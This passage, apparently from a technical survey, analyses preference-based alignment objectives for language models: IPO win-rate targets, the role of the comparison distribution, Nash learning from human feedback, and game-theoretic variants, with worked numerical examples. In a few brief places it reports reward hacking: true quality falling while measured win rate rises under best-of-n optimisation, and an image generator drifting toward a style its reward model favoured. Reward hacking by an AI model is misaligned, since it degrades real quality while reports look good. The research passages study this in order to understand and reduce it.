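IPO's loss assumes that the training pairs and the opponent's responses both come from μ, so a developer who trains on a public dataset also adopts the source of that dataset as the opponent. If that source was a weak model, the target is a policy that beats a weak model. A developer who trains a separate model to predict P(y ≻ y′) can draw opponents from anywhere, but that model may then have to predict preferences for pairs unlike any in its training data.

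Fixed training pairs cause a second problem. Calandriello and colleagues warn that a policy can learn bad responses that are missing from the pairs and still have a low loss. Zhang and Ranganath point out that drawing the pairs from the starting model is not enough, because the policy moves away from that model during training. Fresh pairs from the current policy would cover the responses it now produces, but with IPO they also change the opponent, and therefore the target.

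A mismatch between the opponent and the baseline can make successful training look like failure. In the three-response example with a uniform μ and τ = 0.1, the win-rate target has these win rates against four possible baselines:

| Baseline | Reference policy | Win-rate target |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over A, B and C | 0.500 | 0.597 |
| Always A | 0.467 | 0.463 |
| Always B | 0.367 | 0.497 |
| Always C | 0.667 | 0.830 |

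Against a baseline that always writes A, the tuned policy does slightly worse than the policy it started from. Training still worked correctly, since the tuned policy is the exact optimum of the objective. Someone who saw only this baseline might mistake the result for a bug. Reporting win rates against several baselines, including the one used as μ, would make the cause clear.

### What a choice of μ can guarantee

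The threshold of 1/9 comes from a simple ratio. If A beats both rivals by a margin m above one half, and B beats C by a margin b, the same subtraction gives

P(A ≻ μ) − P(B ≻ μ) = m − b μ_C.

B therefore overtakes A when C's share exceeds m/b, which is 0.05/0.45 in the example. No μ fixed in advance can always put a Condorcet winner first, because however small C's share is, some preferences have an m small enough for B to overtake A. If C makes up 1% of μ and b is 0.45, B overtakes A when A wins 50.4% of its comparisons. Chen and colleagues prove the general result with a three-response table of the same shape, in which the margins depend on μ.

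They also prove that if there is a Condorcet winner and the developer may choose μ after seeing the preferences, some μ puts that response first. In the proof, μ consists almost entirely of the winner. The winner then has an average win rate of about one half, since it is mostly compared with itself, and every other response has an average below one half because it loses to the winner. Giving the other responses a small share of μ does not change this order.

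A version of this result holds when the majority preference is cyclic. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside the group. Chen and colleagues show that, if the reference policy is uniform, there is a comparison distribution μ for which the resulting policy gives every member a higher probability than every outsider. They choose μ to be a mixture of the group's members against which each member wins at least half the time. An outsider loses to every member, so its average win rate against the mixture is below one half.

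Choosing a suitable μ is difficult because it depends on the Condorcet winner, which the developer doesn't yet know. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the preferences first, for instance with dueling bandits (algorithms that decide which pair to compare next), but they leave the details to later work. They also argue that suitable distributions are plausible in practice, since people and well-trained models produce good responses more often than a uniform sampler would. By the formula above, this may not be enough when A's margin is small. C must stay below 11% of μ when the margin is 0.05, which a decent model might manage, but below 0.9% when the margin is 0.004.

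Getting the whole ranking right is harder than putting the best response first. Chen and colleagues construct transitive preferences under which the best response can rank anywhere except last by average win rate, depending on μ. The best response beats each of the others only narrowly, while every other response almost always beats those ranked below it. If nearly all comparisons are with the worst response, the best response wins only slightly more than half of them, while the responses ranked between the two win almost all of them, so the best response ranks second from last. It cannot rank strictly last, because its average win rate is always at least one half and the μ-weighted mean of all the average win rates is one half.

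For some transitive preferences, no μ gives the right order. Here is a table of this kind, with the majority ranking running from y₁ down to y₄:

| Response | Against y₁ | Against y₂ | Against y₃ | Against y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| y₂ | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| y₃ | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| y₄ | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Let t be the combined share of y₁ and y₂ in μ. The average of y₁ exceeds that of y₂ by 0.05t − 0.10(1 − t), which is positive only when t is above 2/3. The average of y₃ exceeds that of y₄ by 0.05(1 − t) − 0.10t, which is positive only when t is below 1/3. No μ can therefore order both the top two and the bottom two correctly. A developer who cares only about the best response can accept this, but one who wants the policy's probabilities to reflect the full ranking cannot fix the problem by collecting different comparisons.

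Strong transitivity removes it. When preferences are strongly transitive, a higher-ranked response does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every possible opponent:

- Against an opponent below both, the condition states this directly.
- Against an opponent above both, the opponent beats the lower response at least as often as it beats the higher one.
- Against an opponent between them, the higher response wins at least half the time and the lower one at most half.

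If the higher-ranked response does at least as well against every opponent, it also does at least as well on average, whatever the weights. The win-rate target therefore respects the ranking under every μ, as Chen and colleagues conclude. Conversely, if the order holds under every μ, it holds under one that puts almost all its weight on a single opponent, so the higher response must do at least as well against each opponent. Strong transitivity is therefore exactly the condition under which the order does not depend on μ.

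Whatever the preferences, if judges become more favourable to y against y′ and nothing else changes, the policy's probability of y relative to y′ cannot fall. If P(y ≻ y′) rises by d, the gap between the average win rates of y and y′ against μ grows by d(μ(y) + μ(y′)). The size of the effect therefore depends on μ, and it is almost zero when both responses are rare in μ.

### Stronger opponents and sharper policies

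Even when μ cannot change the order, it can change how strongly the policy favours the best response. For example, there might be two good responses, y₁ and y₂, and a poor one. If judges prefer y₁ to y₂ 70% of the time and y₂ to the poor response with odds of 50 to 1, the Bradley–Terry model implies that they prefer y₁ to the poor response with odds of about 117 to 1. Against either good response, y₁'s win probability is 0.20 higher than y₂'s. Against the poor response, y₁ wins about 99% of the time and y₂ about 98%, a difference of only 0.01.

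If the poor response makes up 90% of μ and the good ones 5% each, the gap in average win probability between y₁ and y₂ is 0.030. At τ = 0.1 with a uniform reference policy, y₁ is then 1.35 times as likely as y₂. If the poor response makes up 20% and the good ones 40% each, the gap is 0.162 and y₁ is about 5 times as likely as y₂. For these two responses, the change in μ has the same effect as dividing τ by 5.4. Values of τ from projects with different comparison data are therefore not directly comparable.

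Chen and colleagues prove a general version for strongly transitive preferences, with an extra condition on how much better one of two responses does than the other against each opponent. When opponents are ranked from best to worst, the better response's average advantage against the first few must never be below its average advantage against all of them. If μ shifts towards better responses, with larger gains in share higher up the ranking, the gap between the two responses grows.

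The condition holds in the example because the good responses differ mostly in how they do against each other. It can fail for two poor responses that both lose to everything good, since adding strong opponents makes them harder to tell apart. Chen and colleagues show that it holds among the good responses when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a small group of good responses stands well above a long tail of bad ones, and the good responses differ enough from one another. The difference required depends on the tail. If the good responses are 1% of all candidates and the tail lies 5 units of reward below them, a preference of about 53% for one good response over another is enough. At the smallest separation the theorem allows, about 2.1 units, the preference must be at least 73%.

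They regard this pattern as common, which seems right for a language model, since most of its possible outputs are nonsense. But μ is a distribution over what some model actually writes, and a good model rarely writes nonsense. In practice, better comparison data probably separate good answers more clearly and also reduce variety.

In the same example, preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, so y₁ has the highest average win rate under every μ. Without a KL penalty, the best policy therefore always writes y₁. With the penalty, the win-rate target still varies with μ, because it depends on the size of the gaps between average win rates as well as their sign. If one response is preferred to another 70% of the time, the gap between their average win rates can be anywhere from nearly 0 to about 0.21. It is largest when the opponents lie midway between the two responses in reward, and close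 to zero when the opponents are far better or far worse than both.

### The reference policy as the opponent

The most common fixed opponent is the reference policy itself. In one idealised case, the best possible win rate against it at each penalty level has an exact formula. This case assumes that all judges agree on a strict ranking of the responses, so the better response always wins, and that the reference policy spreads its probability over so many responses that each one is very unlikely.

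When the comparison responses come from the reference policy, a response's average win probability is its quantile u, the fraction of the reference policy's output that it beats. A response that beats 80% of that output has u = 0.8. For responses drawn from the reference policy, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever reward produced the ranking, because u depends only on the order of the responses. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* calls this quantile the calibrated reward and shows that any policy's win rate against the reference is the average calibrated reward of its responses.

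The win-rate target tilts this uniform distribution by exp(u/τ). The normalising constant is Z = τ(e^(1/τ) − 1), and integrating u against the tilted density gives

win rate = 1/(1 − e^(−1/τ)) − τ,

KL divergence = (win rate)/τ − log Z.

| τ | Win rate | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.61 |

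For small τ, the win rate is close to 1 − τ and the KL divergence is close to log(1/τ) − 1, so halving the share of defeats increases the divergence by about 0.69 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural).

Best-of-n sampling comes close to this optimum without any training. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the opponent is one more response from the reference policy, each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). Its KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n.

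| Method | Win rate | KL divergence | Best possible win rate at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.667 | 0.19 | 0.676 |
| Best of 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 | 0.804 |
| Best of 10 | 0.909 | 1.40 | 0.910 |

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, get closer still to the optimum by setting the number of samples to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. At the same expected reward, the divergence of this method exceeds the optimum by at most 0.007 nats. The Poisson mean can also vary continuously, whereas n must be a whole number.

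The formulas are less reliable when the reference policy often gives the same response. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate and that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the divergence, which earlier papers had treated as exact. If only two answers exist and the reference policy gives each half the time, the divergence of best-of-n never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The win rate never exceeds 0.75. A prompt like "What is the capital of France?" is closer to this case than to the idealised one, in which responses never repeat.

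Disagreement among judges matters more, because it pulls the responses' average win probabilities towards one half and leaves less to gain. Zhang and Ranganath analyse fine-tuning on the preferred response from each pair, where both responses come from the starting model. If training succeeds fully, the win rate against that model is one half plus twice the variance of the average win probabilities. With a strict ranking, these averages are uniform between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12 and the win rate is 2/3, the same as best of two. In the three-response example, the variance is only 0.016 and the win rate is 0.53.

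A reward that simply prefers longer answers has the same curve of win rate against divergence as one that tracks quality perfectly, as long as the reward being optimised also decides which response wins. A good curve therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but is no evidence that the reward was worth optimising. For a class of methods that includes best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues prove that the true quality of responses either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once as the method optimises an imperfect reward more strongly. In the familiar bad case, true quality rises and then falls, while the measured win rate keeps rising.

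### Win rates as rewards in recent training

Several training methods from 2025 and 2026 use win rates directly as rewards. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) considers a policy that gets several attempts at each prompt and counts only the best. For most rewards, the optimal policy depends on a distribution that the developer does not know in advance. If the reward is instead a response's quantile among the reference policy's responses, the optimal policy has an explicit formula, because the quantiles are uniformly distributed whatever the original reward was. The developer estimates the quantiles once, from a stored bank of reference responses, and reuses them, so the comparison distribution μ stays fixed throughout training.

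Other methods compare responses within a group, building on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt from the current policy and scores each relative to the group's average. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the simplest case of its method is GRPO where the reward is a response's average preference score against the rest of the group. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which studies long-form writing, uses the win rate over all pairs in the group as a baseline for its own method.

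Some evidence suggests that relative rewards are harder to exploit. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained an image generator to maximise a reward model's scores, and the images drifted towards a dark style that the reward model scored highly. A second version used the same scores only to decide which image won each pair in a group, and rewarded each image by its share of wins. The drift was much weaker, and since the reward model was the same, the improvement must come from how training used its scores. If the higher score always wins, only an image's rank in its group matters, so one extreme score cannot dominate an update. However, the result covers only one kind of drift, and training would still reward dark images if the reward model ranked them first.

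*IRPM* (2026) describes comparing every pair of responses as common, but tries to avoid it because the number of comparisons grows quickly with group size. A group of 16 needs 120 comparisons, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel any effect of position. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) offers a method that needs fewer, in which one response in the group serves as a shared anchor for all the others. It considers this more consistent than pairing responses at random. *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out that rewards then depend on which responses are compared.

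In the three-response example, B scores 0.40 more than A when the anchor is C, but 0.05 less when the anchor is A or B. Over many groups with randomly chosen anchors, the average scores are the same as those from comparing every pair, but in any one group the anchor can determine which response the update favours.

With either kind of group comparison, μ is the current policy, so it changes during training. Against a uniform μ, the win-rate target at τ = 0.1 favours B and gives C a probability of only 4%. Once the policy reaches that target, C's share is below 1/9, so a new round of comparisons within the group favours A.

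## The Nash target: doing well against every rival policy

A fixed μ may leave out the most important rivals, and its responses can become too easy to beat once training has changed the policy. Munos and colleagues therefore replace μ with an opponent that chooses its own policy.

### The preference game

Two players each choose a policy, π and π′. Both policies answer the same prompt, and a randomly drawn judge picks the better response. The first player's payoff is P(π ≻ π′) and the second player's is P(π′ ≻ π), so the payoffs always sum to one. The aim is to find

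π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

the policy with the best win rate against whichever opponent suits it worst. If both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

The value of the game, meaning the win rate that best play secures, is exactly one half. A policy wins half of its comparisons with itself, so a player who sees the opponent's policy before choosing can always secure one half by copying it. The player who commits first therefore cannot guarantee more than one half. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, committing first to the right policy secures as much as replying does, so the first player can also guarantee one half.

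A solution of the game therefore wins at least half of its comparisons with any rival policy. To check whether a policy is a solution, we only need to test it against rivals that always write the same response, because a rival that mixes responses gets the average of their results. In the three-response example, the policy that always writes A passes because the lowest entry in A's row is 0.50. Every other policy fails because a rival that always writes A beats it.

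The guarantee applies to the average preference across all judges. If the same 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, a policy that always writes it meets the guarantee, even if the other 49% prefer something else every time. The guarantee holds for each prompt separately if the policy can answer each prompt independently. A network that uses the same parameters for all prompts may meet it only on average across prompts.

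### The von Neumann winner

The idea predates its use on language models. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, trace it to *Contextual Dueling Bandits* by Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015). One application of dueling bandits was web search, where a search engine can mix results from two candidate rankings on one page and record which ranking's results a user responds to. This gives more reliable feedback than asking users to rate a ranking on its own.

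Earlier work on dueling bandits had mostly assumed a Condorcet winner, an option that beats all the others. Dudík and colleagues replaced it with a von Neumann winner, a probability distribution over options that beats or ties every option. They scored a win as +1 and a loss as −1, so the value of their game is zero instead of one half. The minimax theorem guarantees that a von Neumann winner exists for any preferences. If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner is unique and puts all its probability on that winner. The maximal lottery mentioned earlier is the same distribution.

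Dudík and colleagues also point out that adding copies of an option can change which option has the highest Borda score, but a von Neumann winner remains unbeaten. Adding one more near-copy of C to the earlier pool of ten answers moved B ahead of A on average win probability. The von Neumann winner uses only versions of A before and after this addition.

### Adding the KL penalty

Munos and colleagues charge each player for departing from the reference policy. The first player's payoff becomes

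P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

The opponent's penalty has a plus sign because a penalty on the opponent counts in the first player's favour. The payoffs P_τ(π ≻ π′) and P_τ(π′ ≻ π) still sum to one, so the value of the game is still one half. The Nash target is the equilibrium policy of this penalised game.

Suppose there are finitely many responses and the reference policy gives each a positive probability. The first player's payoff is then concave in π, because the win rate is linear in π and the KL divergence is convex. For the same reasons, the payoff is convex in π′. Maurice Sion's generalisation of the minimax theorem covers such games, so an equilibrium exists.

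At an equilibrium where both players use π*, neither can do better while the other stays put. The first player then faces the win-rate problem with μ = π*, and the general solution for a fixed f applies:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ π*)/τ ).

The Nash target is therefore the win-rate target whose comparison distribution is the policy itself. Because π* appears on both sides of the equation, it can't be computed by simply evaluating one side. Researchers have developed several algorithms for approaching the solution.

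The same argument leads to a short proof of uniqueness. Under a fixed f, any policy falls short of the optimum by τ times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. Against an opponent who uses π*, the optimum is one half, so

P_τ(π ≻ π*) = 1/2 − τ KL(π ‖ π*).

Suppose that π₁ and π₂ both satisfy the fixed-point equation. Then π₁ scores 1/2 − τ KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) against π₂, and π₂ scores 1/2 − τ KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) against π₁. These scores must sum to one, so both divergences are zero and the policies are the same. The players also cannot use different policies at equilibrium. In a symmetric constant-sum game, each of those policies would also form an equilibrium with itself, and we have just shown that at most one policy can.

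Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness with a more general theorem about concave games, but their proof also works because the preference terms cancel and only KL terms remain. Without the KL penalty, there can be many equilibria. For example, if half of all people prefer each answer to the necklace question, every policy is an equilibrium.

### Quantal response equilibrium

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) identifies the fixed point as a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, players choose only best replies. In a quantal response equilibrium, they are more likely to choose better actions but still sometimes choose worse ones, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Economists use the concept to model people who don't always make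 the best choice.

*Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) describes where the exponential form comes from. Suppose each player sees the payoffs with random errors from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, and picks the action that looks best. The chance of picking an action is then proportional to exp(true payoff / size of the errors). *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022) gives the formulas for two players, in which each player's strategy is an exponential function of the payoffs against the other.

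For the Nash target, τ plays the role of the error size. The match is exact if the reference policy is uniform. Otherwise, the reference policy makes some responses more likely from the start. The motivation differs even though the mathematics is the same. A tuned language model gives some probability to worse responses because training penalised it for moving away from the reference policy, so we need not assume that it evaluates them wrongly.

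### What the guarantee becomes

With the penalty, a rival can win more than half of its comparisons with π*. Since the two payoffs sum to one, the expression for P_τ(π ≻ π*) gives P_τ(π* ≻ π′) = 1/2 + τ KL(π′ ‖ π*), and writing out the penalties gives

P(π* ≻ π′) = 1/2 + τ KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π*).

The last term is never negative, so

P(π* ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

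If a rival is no further from the reference policy than π* is, it beats π* at most half the time. This includes the reference policy itself. A rival that is further away may beat π* more than half the time, but its win rate exceeds one half by at most τ times the extra divergence.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, correctly state the guarantee as J(π*, π) ≥ 0.5 for every π. Because J is the penalised payoff, this does not guarantee a win rate of at least 50% against every rival.

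The difference can be large. In the three-response example with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, a rival that always writes A wins 52.3% of its comparisons with the Nash target, while the inequality would allow up to 58.5%. At τ = 1, a rival that always writes B wins 61%, and the inequality's lower bound on the target's win rate is below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

### A and B under different penalties

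The table compares the Nash target with the win-rate target for a uniform μ. The reference policy is uniform throughout, and the probabilities are listed in the order A, B, C.

| τ | Nash target | Win-rate target, uniform μ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35, 0.37, 0.28 | 0.34, 0.38, 0.28 |
| 0.18 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 | 0.33, 0.57, 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.54, 0.41, 0.05 | 0.26, 0.71, 0.04 |
| 0.02 | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99, 0.00 |
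| No penalty | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

As the penalty weakens, the Nash target moves towards A and the win-rate target moves towards B. At τ = 1 the two targets are nearly the same, and both favour B. A strong penalty keeps the Nash target so close to the reference policy that playing against itself is almost the same as playing against the reference.

The lead still changes between A and B when C makes up 1/9 of the opponent's responses, but here the opponent is the policy itself, so A and B have 4/9 each. A's average win probability then exceeds C's by 0.25. For A to be four times as likely as C, exp(0.25/τ) must equal 4, so τ is about 0.18. The Nash target gives the Condorcet winner the highest probability only when τ is below that value.

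The equilibrium of the penalised game also depends on the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy draws uniformly from a pool with one copy each of A and B and four copies of C. B then leads at τ = 0.1, although A leads when the pool has only one C. With the penalty, copies can therefore change the equilibrium if they make that kind of response more common under the reference policy.

The Nash target is better protected against an adaptive rival than the win-rate target, but it wins less often against a fixed baseline. At τ = 0.1, the Nash target wins 47.7% of comparisons with a rival that always writes A, while the win-rate target wins 46.3%. Against the win-rate target, the Nash target wins 50.4%. But against a uniform draw from the three responses, it wins 56.4%, compared with 59.7% for the win-rate target. Part of this gap arises because the Nash target stays closer to the reference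 policy, with a divergence of 0.25 instead of 0.38. However, the win-rate target at τ = 0.18 reaches 56.9% with a divergence of 0.17, so the Nash target falls short of the highest win rate possible against that baseline at its divergence.

Tiapkin and colleagues measure a policy's distance from equilibrium by how far the best possible reply to it scores above one half, including penalties. At τ = 0.1, this gap is 0.058 for the uniform reference policy, 0.021 for the win-rate target and zero for the Nash target. Training against a fixed uniform opponent therefore removes more than half of the reference policy's gap.

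### One response or a mixture

With a positive τ, the Nash target gives some probability to everything the reference policy can write. Without the KL penalty, it may put all its probability on one response. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, if there are no ties, an equilibrium in which each player always writes the same response exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. When there is a Condorcet winner, that equilibrium is the only one.

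If no response beats all the others, every equilibrium mixes at least three responses. Two are not enough, because one of them must beat the other, and a rival policy that always produced the stronger one would win more than half its comparisons with the mixture. Even when some responses form a cycle, the equilibrium may not be a mixture. In one of the paper's examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them, with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, so the equilibrium policy always produces the fourth.

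The paper also proves that when a fixed number of labellers rank the responses, the probability of a Condorcet winner tends to zero as the number of responses grows. With three labellers and bounded differences in popularity, this probability falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses. The paper concludes that the Nash approach is likely to preserve minority preferences. Like the paper's theorem on cycles, the result about Condorcet winners is partly due to the small number of labellers. With enough labellers, the most popular response under the same model is a Condorcet winner unless there is a tie for first place.

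Cai and Zheng (2026) object in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that the unpenalised equilibrium gives minorities nothing when there is a Condorcet winner, because the policy collapses onto the majority's favourite, just as one trained on a reward can. Whether the Nash target preserves variety therefore depends on whether the majority preferences contain a cycle at the top.

Without a KL penalty, the Nash and fitted-reward targets pick the same response whenever a Condorcet winner also has the highest average win probability under the training distribution μ. Strong transitivity ensures this for every μ, and so does the Bradley–Terry model, because it implies strong transitivity.

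With a penalty, the targets can favour the same response to different degrees. If there are only two responses, the difference between their average win probabilities is P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 for any opponent, so the Nash target equals the win-rate target for every μ. With more responses, the difference can depend on the opponent, which for the Nash target is the policy itself. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example with two good responses and a poor one, the win-rate target made y₁ about 5 times as likely as y₂ at τ = 0.1 when the poor response made up a fifth of μ. The Nash target makes y₁ about 7 times as likely, because the policy almost never produces the poor response and the good ones are therefore compared mostly with each other.

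### Three types of judge

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash target suits a diverse population better than a reward does. Their example has three responses and three types of people. Type 1 always prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 always prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 always prefers y₃ to y₂. Each type is indifferent between the responses in the other two pairs. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other two types make up 1/3 + ε/2 each.

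An indifferent person picks each side half the time, so for the whole population

P(y₂ ≻ y₁) = 2/3 − ε/2, P(y₁ ≻ y₃) = 2/3 + ε/4, P(y₃ ≻ y₂) = 2/3 + ε/4.

For small ε this is a cycle, and the unpenalised equilibrium must make all three responses equally good replies. This requires each response's probability to be proportional to the margin by which one of the other two beats the other. For y₃, that is the margin between y₂ and y₁, 1/6 − ε/2. For y₁ and y₂, the relevant margins are both 1/6 + ε/4. The three margins sum to one half, so doubling them gives the equilibrium:

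π*(y₁) = 1/3 + ε/2, π*(y₂) = 1/3 + ε/2, π*(y₃) = 1/3 − ε.

Under a uniform μ, the average win probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 1/2 + ε/4, 1/2 − ε/4 and 1/2. A reward model therefore ranks y₁ first if ε is positive and y₂ first if ε is negative. Munos and colleagues conclude that RLHF jumps from always producing y₂ to always producing y₁ as ε rises through zero, while the Nash equilibrium changes smoothly.

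The comparison is fair only if neither method uses a penalty, but standard RLHF uses one. For any τ above zero, the fitted-reward target also changes smoothly, and at ε = 0 it equals the reference policy. The table shows the case ε = 0.03 with a uniform reference policy.

| Target | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, no penalty | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Fitted-reward, no penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
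| Nash, τ = 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Fitted-reward, τ = 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Fitted-reward, τ = 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

At the same τ, the fitted-reward target is still the more sensitive of the two. Most of the difference again comes from the units. Multiplying τ by four for the fitted-reward target brings the two policies within about two percentage points of each other. When τ is very small, the fitted-reward target changes so steeply near ε = 0 that the change is practically a jump.

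The unpenalised Nash equilibrium does not always change smoothly with people's preferences either. On the necklace question, it switches from always giving the short answer to always giving the long one when the share of people who prefer the long answer rises from 49.9% to 50.1%. In the three-types example, the cycle prevents such a jump.

The equilibrium probabilities also don't follow the sizes of the groups. When type 1 becomes rarer, y₂ gains probability and y₃ loses it, even though type 1 is the only type that ever prefers y₂ to anything. At ε = 0.3, type 1 is 3.3% of the population and the other two types are 48.3% each, and the equilibrium is about (0.48, 0.48, 0.03).

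So the policy writes y₂ almost half the time, although 48% of people prefer y₃ to it and only 3% prefer it to anything. A policy that always wrote y₁ would disappoint only the 3% who prefer y₂. That policy is not the equilibrium because y₂ beats y₁ 51.7% of the time, and an equilibrium policy cannot lose to any rival more than half the time. Here, maximising the unpenalised reward, which leads to y₁, seems to serve the population better. The example supports a narrower claim than the one about diversity, namely that the Nash equilibrium mixes the responses even without a penalty when preferences form a balanced cycle.

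### Games with cautious players

Several variants change the players' objectives. Horwitz and colleagues object that an average win probability hides how much a response's results vary. If the opponent writes each of two responses half the time, a response that ties with both has the same average as one that always beats the first and loses to the second.

They replace the average with a convex risk measure, a tool from finance that can mark down uncertain outcomes. The most cautious such measure scores each response by its worst match-up alone. In the three-response example, A scores highest on this measure, so with a uniform reference policy the target would favour A at every τ, including τ = 1, where the ordinary Nash target favours B.

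Two cautious players can both value an even gamble at less than one half, so their valuations need not sum to one. Horwitz and colleagues prove that the penalised game still has a unique equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, so a developer can still train a single model against itself. In their experiments, the risk-adjusted policies had no statistically significant loss in overall win rate and did better on safety.

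Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, instead consider errors in the estimated preferences. Their adversary chooses both a rival policy and the preference probabilities, subject to a fixed limit on the total KL divergence from the estimates. Narrow majorities are the easiest to overturn. In the three-response example, lowering P(A ≻ B) from 0.55 to 0.50 uses a divergence of only 0.005, while lowering P(B ≻ C) from 0.95 to 0.50 uses 0.83. The Nash target relies on A's narrow wins, so it is directly vulnerable to this kind of uncertainty.

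Letting the adversary control the preferences makes the problem harder. The minimax theorem no longer applies, the game loses its unique equilibrium, and even finding the worst case for one given policy can be hard. Ahmed and colleagues solve an approximate version that gives a lower bound on the worst case. Their policy had a better worst-case value than a standard Nash method on every small test problem, and outside language-model judges preferred it in five of six summarisation set-ups. They describe these experiments as illustrations and say they do not verify any guarantee.

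### Taking turns

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, let one player move first. A leader writes a response, and a follower reads it and tries to write a better one. The leader aims to write a response that does well against the follower's best reply. Without a penalty, the leader gains nothing by randomising, because the follower sees the actual response, so there is always a solution in which both players choose deterministically.

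Suppose that 40% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B, so the leader wins 40%, 35% or 25% of comparisons, respectively. The leader therefore chooses A, the favourite of the largest group. The ordinary Nash equilibrium gives A probability 0.5, B 0.2 and C 0.3. These probabilities again don't follow the group sizes, since B gets less than C although more people like B best.

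The leader does not have the guarantee of one half, since it loses 60% of comparisons with the follower. But the developer gains a second policy trained to improve a given answer. If the three groups are equally large, the first response, the follower's reply and the reply to that reply cover all three options, so every user sees their favourite within three attempts. Three independent draws from the Nash equilibrium include a given user's favourite only 70% of the time.

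Pásztor and colleagues tested this on a half-billion-parameter model, with a learned preference model as the judge. The leader tied with a model trained by a Nash method, while the follower's revisions scored 59% against that model. The Nash-trained model scored only 49% when it tried to improve its own answers, and the trained follower scored 60% on the same task, so asking for an improvement did not by itself explain the gain. In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the follower did better than the leader on AlpacaEval but followed the exact instructions in another benchmark less often (62% against 72%).

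### More than two players

Wu and colleagues train each policy against a group of opponents because, they argue, real preferences come from many sources and a single opponent gives too narrow a signal. They report better results on instruction-following benchmarks than two-player methods. But when each player maximises its average win rate against the others, the target may be the same as in the two-player game. Cai and Zheng point out that if all the opponents use the two-player Nash policy, the average win rate against them equals the win rate against any one of them, so the Nash policy is still an equilibrium. On this view, any improvement comes from the training process, for instance from using a more varied set of opponents.

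Cai and Zheng propose a game that does change the target. It suits a product that shows a user k responses and lets the user pick one. Each of k + 1 players tries to write a response that beats all k of the others at once. If all players use the same policy, each succeeds with probability at most 1/(k + 1). At equilibrium, no player can raise that probability by switching policies. So if the model draws k responses from the equilibrium policy, a single response from any rival beats all of them at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. The k responses therefore win or tie at least k/(k + 1) of the time, and no method can guarantee more in general.

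Suppose 60% of people prefer the long answer to the necklace question and 40% prefer the short one. The two-player Nash policy always gives the long answer, so a second draw adds nothing, and the other 40% still prefer a rival that gives the short answer. In the three-player game for k = 2, the equilibrium policy gives the long answer about 55% of the time. Two draws then match or beat any rival for 88% of users. However, this equilibrium is harder to find. With more than two players, the game is no longer a contest between two sides with opposite interests, and there is no general proof that a policy trained against copies of itself converges to the equilibrium.

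## The targets read as voting rules

If each person always gives the same verdict on a given pair, P(y ≻ y′) is the share of people who prefer y to y′. A target then combines these preferences into one policy, much as a voting rule combines votes into a result. The two main rules already have names in social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences, which also provides several tests for comparing them.

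### The Borda count and the maximal lottery

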